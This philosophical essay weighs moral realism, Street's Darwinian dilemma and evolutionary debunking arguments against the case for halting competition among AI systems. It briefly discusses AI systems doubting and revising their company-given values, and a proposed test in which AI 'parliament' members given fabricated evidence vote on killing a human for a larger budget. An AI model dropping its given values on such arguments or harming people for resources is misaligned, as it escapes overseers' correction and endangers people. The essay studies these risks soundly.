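Anyone who searches for new values needs some reason to prefer rare kind ones to rare cruel ones. Moral realists think such a reason exists regardless of what anyone values. On their view, torturing minds for fun would be wrong even if every system that survived competition enjoyed it. Anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true independently of what anyone values. The disagreement matters here because it affects whether there is anything to discover by reflecting on values once competition stops.

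### Where reflection could lead

Suppose a moral question has a right answer and careful thinkers tend to find it. In each round, 5 per cent of the systems that are wrong adopt the right answer, and 1 per cent of those that are right abandon it. If every system has one successor, the share that is right settles at about 83 per cent, whatever it was at the start. After 50 rounds, populations that started at 10 and 90 per cent differ by less than 4 percentage points.

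Now suppose that competition continues and that systems with the right answer leave 10 per cent fewer successors. Their share settles at about 43 per cent instead. Halting competition would remove this distortion, and the people who imposed the halt would not be choosing the answer. But if systems with the right answer left 10 per cent more successors, competition would raise their share to about 93 per cent, and a halt would do harm. So even if reflection finds moral truths, the case for a halt depends on whether selection favours the systems that have found them.

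Moral truths might also exist but have little influence on anyone. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people will converge on an accurate moral view and also want to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning to do whatever is good because it is good. A mother who loves her child wants something good, but she may not have this general desire. The party that wants as much suffering as possible could learn that suffering is bad and carry on as before. The essay argues against expecting this convergence even under reasonably good conditions, and rejects present moral agreement and past moral progress as reasons for optimism. Without such convergence, the values present when a halt begins could have a lasting influence even if some of them are false.

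Anti-realists hold several views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, error theorists think that moral judgements are meant to state truths but never do, much as atheists think of religious claims. A. J. Ayer, a noncognitivist, thought that "Stealing money is wrong" is neither true nor false and only expresses disapproval. Constructivists think that moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on what people value or would value after reflection.

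On these views, there is no independent moral truth to make people with different starting points converge. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* says that ethics has many "free parameters". Even people who agree that only pleasure matters may disagree about which experiences are best. If there were ten such choices, and two groups had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would have only about an 11 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

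The date of the halt matters a lot. Suppose half of all AI systems care about animals, and competition shrinks their numbers by 5 per cent a year relative to the rest. They would have half the votes if competition halted today, but only about 18 per cent if it halted in thirty years. A realist can ask which date gives reflection a better chance of finding the moral truth. An anti-realist can care just as much about the date, but cannot say that one date is correct regardless of what anyone values. Whoever has the power to set the date will probably pick one that suits their own values.

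### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gives the best-known argument that evolution makes realism hard to believe in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that thought it had reason to seek out life-threatening danger would leave few descendants. People in very different cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that one favour deserves another. Hardly anyone thinks that a person who deliberately harms you deserves a reward.

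Selection influenced people's considered judgements indirectly, by shaping the unreflective tendencies behind them, some of which chimpanzees seem to share. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might think their own survival mattered only when it was useful to the community.

A realist has to explain how this influence relates to independent moral truths. One option is to say that the two are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. On this option, our values would likewise match the moral truths only by luck, so most of them are probably mistaken.

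Street argues that if selection has contaminated most of people's values, reflection can't be relied on to correct them, because people can test a value only against their other values, together with the facts. Thousands of years of reflection after a halt to competition would have the same problem.

The realist can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that humans were perhaps selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. On her alternative, the adaptive link account, the judgement that one should return a favour works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It connects a situation with a response that helped our ancestors reproduce.

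The two accounts explain the same judgements, but Street's does so without assuming any independent moral truths. An explanation of why people notice cliffs has to mention cliffs, because people who failed to notice them were more likely to fall. But we can explain why parents care for their children by saying that caring parents had more surviving descendants, without assuming that they were right to care.

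Street concludes that things have value because creatures value them. On this view, a broken leg is bad because selection produced creatures that take it to be bad, and because they still judge it bad after examining that judgement in light of their other values. People can still be wrong about whether a particular thing is good or bad, by standards that follow from their own attitudes.

Her conclusion complicates the case for a halt. If creatures with other evolutionary histories would have other values, and what is good for them to do depends on those values, then AI systems reshaped by competition would be acting well by standards different from ours rather than making a mistake. People today could still have strong reasons to prevent that future, but those reasons would come from their own values.

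Street adds that any cause that shapes values strongly enough, not just Darwinian selection, raises the same dilemma. A realist therefore cannot escape it by halting selection. AI systems would still get their values from training, persuasion and their makers' choices, and the realist would have to show that these sources lead towards the truth.

### Realist replies

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune thinks Street is probably right to reject tracking but denies that realists need it. Suppose pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. Evolution led people to value food, company and their children's welfare largely by making these things pleasant. This made them good and also led people to believe they were good, without any ancestor having to detect a moral truth. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony". The philosopher David Enoch offers a similar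 reply, which assumes that survival is good.

Skarsaune does not need to assume that pleasure is good. This matters because a critic may object that natural selection would have made people think well of pleasure whether or not it was good. If it isn't good, he says, most of our values are probably mistaken, and realists would have to accept that anyway. This seems a fair answer to the charge that realism leads to absurd results, but it gives no reason to think that pleasure is good.

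The reply also covers only part of what people value. Evolution seems to have favoured other tendencies, such as returning harm for harm and treating outsiders worse. Skarsaune thinks these influence people's beliefs less, since Christian ethics rejects the first and most people he knows reject the second.

The harmony may not extend to AI. If a system feels nothing, competition could give it any aim that helps it succeed without making that aim good for it. If systems did take pleasure in acquiring energy, acquiring it would usually be good for them, but that alone would not give anyone else a reason to provide it.

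Other realists defend the view that evolved moral beliefs track moral truths. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to this view are flawed. If that is right, selection may have helped humans find moral truths, which would weaken the general case for ending competition among AI systems. But competition for subscribers might not affect AI systems in the same way that competition affected human ancestors who depended on one another.

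The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, which is that Street's argument proves too much. If it works against reasons for action that are independent of our attitudes, it should also work against independent reasons for belief, and it seems crazy to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street thinks her argument probably does extend to reasons for belief, which makes her position consistent, but many people will find it harder to accept.

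### Debunking and the choice of values for AI

Philosophers call arguments like Street's "evolutionary debunking arguments." Dale and Saad illustrate the idea with a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

Dale and Saad argue that debunking bears on which values people should give AI systems, however they choose those values. Suppose developers want AI to follow human preferences. Many people might want to revise their preferences after learning where they came from, so the developers would have to decide whether to use the original preferences or the revised ones.

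If developers prefer a fair vote, debunking could affect who gets to vote. People might exclude digital minds because of a bias that evolved when their ancestors could cooperate only with certain kinds of partner. That origin has nothing to do with whether digital minds matter, so the bias wouldn't justify excluding them. In the arrangement with 100 equal parties, the same argument could change who counts as a party. If developers instead try to build a moral theory into an AI, debunking might rule out some theories and give them reason to reconsider others they had dismissed.

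Philosophers have aimed local debunking arguments at egoism, the desire for retribution and favouring one's own species. Each of these leaves other values that can be used to make corrections. The most ambitious debunking argument is global. Its conclusion is that human values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. A developer could not avoid this problem by telling an AI to follow whichever moral theory is true, because the argument also debunks the value judgement that this is the right instruction.

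Anti-realism offers less protection from debunking than it seems to. Suppose moral truth is whatever people's values would become after fully informed reflection, and someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If that belief would not survive reflection on the relevant evolutionary facts, those facts count against it, even though its truth depends on attitudes.

AI systems could also apply such arguments to their own values. If a system knew that a company had given it those values to please customers, it would have reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad think that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. If a system ignores a good debunking argument, people can correct the mistake later, but accepting a bad one could make a safe system dangerous.

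Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs that think differently from one another and act only with a high level of agreement, so an argument that fooled some members would usually lead to inaction. One test would be to give the members fabricated evidence that humans evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a human, without knowing that the human is imaginary, in return for a slightly larger budget. This is a case for slow change rather than permanently fixed values, since Dale and Saad also want overseers to be able to correct the parliament's mistakes.

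### Does debunking support a halt?

If selection does not track moral truth, further selection will improve AI systems' values only by luck. That seems to support ending the competition. But a halt would not correct the values AI systems already have, just as taking Street's boat out of the wind would not turn it towards Bermuda. Ending the competition would therefore do little to reassure anyone who thinks those values are already badly wrong.

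A more serious difficulty is that people want to stop competition among AI systems because they value things like consciousness, play and fairness, and selection helped to shape those values too. An argument that discredits all human values because of this origin would support neither side, since it would discredit these reasons for stopping competition along with every reason for letting it continue, including a love of growth or a wish to survive.

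Local arguments are more useful, but they do not all support a halt. If concern for strangers survives debunking, it makes sense to protect it from a contest that would eliminate it. But some people may want a halt mainly so that the future belongs to minds like theirs, and that motive looks rather like the in-group favouritism that local arguments are meant to debunk. The resemblance gives some support to Hanson's complaint that people fear changed AI descendants while accepting changed human ones. A supporter of the halt would do better to object to suffering, or to a world without conscious life, whatever kind of mind inherits the future.

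### Selection as the measure of worth

The arguments so far assume that winning and being worthwhile are different. Some writers deny this or come close to it. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution as a movement towards greater complexity, consciousness and love, ending in union with God at what he called the Omega Point. He thought history had a goal, so he did not expect an asteroid to end it early. The British philosopher Nick Land has a much colder view, in which capitalism already tends towards power and intelligence pursued for their own sake.

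There is an argument for trusting selection. If Millidge is right that competition produced many human values, no earlier creature could have said that these were worth having. If the first bacteria had halted selection to protect what they had, there would be no music. Competing AI systems might likewise come to have interests that we cannot imagine. On this view, a halt gives up whatever selection would have created next in order to protect what exists now. That is a substantive moral choice, and supporters of a halt should admit it even if they think it is right.

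The view is harder to defend as a general theory. If selection only *reveals* what is worthwhile, we need some reason to think it does so reliably, and Street's objection to the tracking account applies. Plague germs also count against the view, because they succeed under selection without seeming worthwhile.

On the view that selection *constitutes* what is worthwhile, being good just means winning, so a successful halt to competition could not be bad. A singleton that stopped competition forever would have won the last contest, so it would be as good as anything could be. A defender of this view could reply that continued competition matters more than who wins, but would then be valuing competition for some reason other than victory. If the reason were, for example, that competition creates variety or intelligence, it would be an open question whether a halt that left room for experiment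 would create enough of both.

### What convergence would prove

The choice of a starting point would matter less if reflection led everyone to the same conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* says it does not seem impossible that all "philosophically ambitious" institutions would eventually behave very similarly, even from a very wide range of starting points. This might happen if some form of moral realism is true.

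Values might also converge through Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds. In a large enough universe, many distant agents may reason in much the same way. Each could then treat its own willingness to compromise as evidence that the others are compromising too, which would give it a reason to put some weight on their values without ever contacting them. If either explanation were correct, only institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions could keep very different values permanently. It would then matter much less when competition stopped, provided that nobody banned inquiry into those questions.

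Convergence would not show that the shared values were true. The first possibility in Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* is that most intelligent beings share similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer, and advanced civilisations tend to discover them. A reader of the post pointed out that shared preferences could have other causes, such as evolution.

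Bargaining could produce agreement too. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision* describes two hypothetical AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that both decide against occupying many star systems, but for different reasons. Angel-4 may be keeping its side of a bargain with civilisations it will never meet. If DeepSaint-2 thinks that occupying the systems is simply wrong, the two behave alike despite having different values. One way to tell them apart would be to ask what each would do if it were certain that no other civilisation existed, since Angel-4 would then have no reason to hold back.

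Convergence is stronger evidence of moral truths the less likely it would be without them. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that reflection can find moral truths. She expects groups to converge 90 per cent of the time if it can, and 30 per cent of the time if it cannot, perhaps because they all had similar training. Seeing them converge should raise her confidence to 75 per cent. If the groups had very different origins and no reason to bargain, she might lower the 30 per cent figure to 5, and seeing them converge should then raise her confidence to about 95 per cent.

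A failure to converge would not refute realism either, since some groups might be bad at ethics or not care about it. But it would weaken the hope that reflection would correct a poorly timed halt.

The answers below are for a halt that stops selection among AI lineages but lets them revise their values.

| View | Does a halt choose values? | Does its timing matter? | Could reflection correct a bad start? |
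|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist, and reflection finds them and motivates people to act on them | No | Only a little, since different starts lead to the same place | Yes |
| Moral truths exist, but minds often miss them or do not care | Not outright, but it favours the values already present | Yes | Perhaps, but not reliably |
| Moral truth depends on what people would value after reflection | Partly, by influencing whose values set the standard | Yes | Yes, by the standards of those who reflect |
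| No moral claims are true | Not outright, but it favours the values already present | Yes, to anyone who cares which values prevail | It could correct factual mistakes and conflicts between aims, but could not find a moral truth |
| Selection determines what is worthwhile | Yes, because it rejects whatever further competition would have produced | Yes, because an earlier halt gives up more | No, only further selection could |
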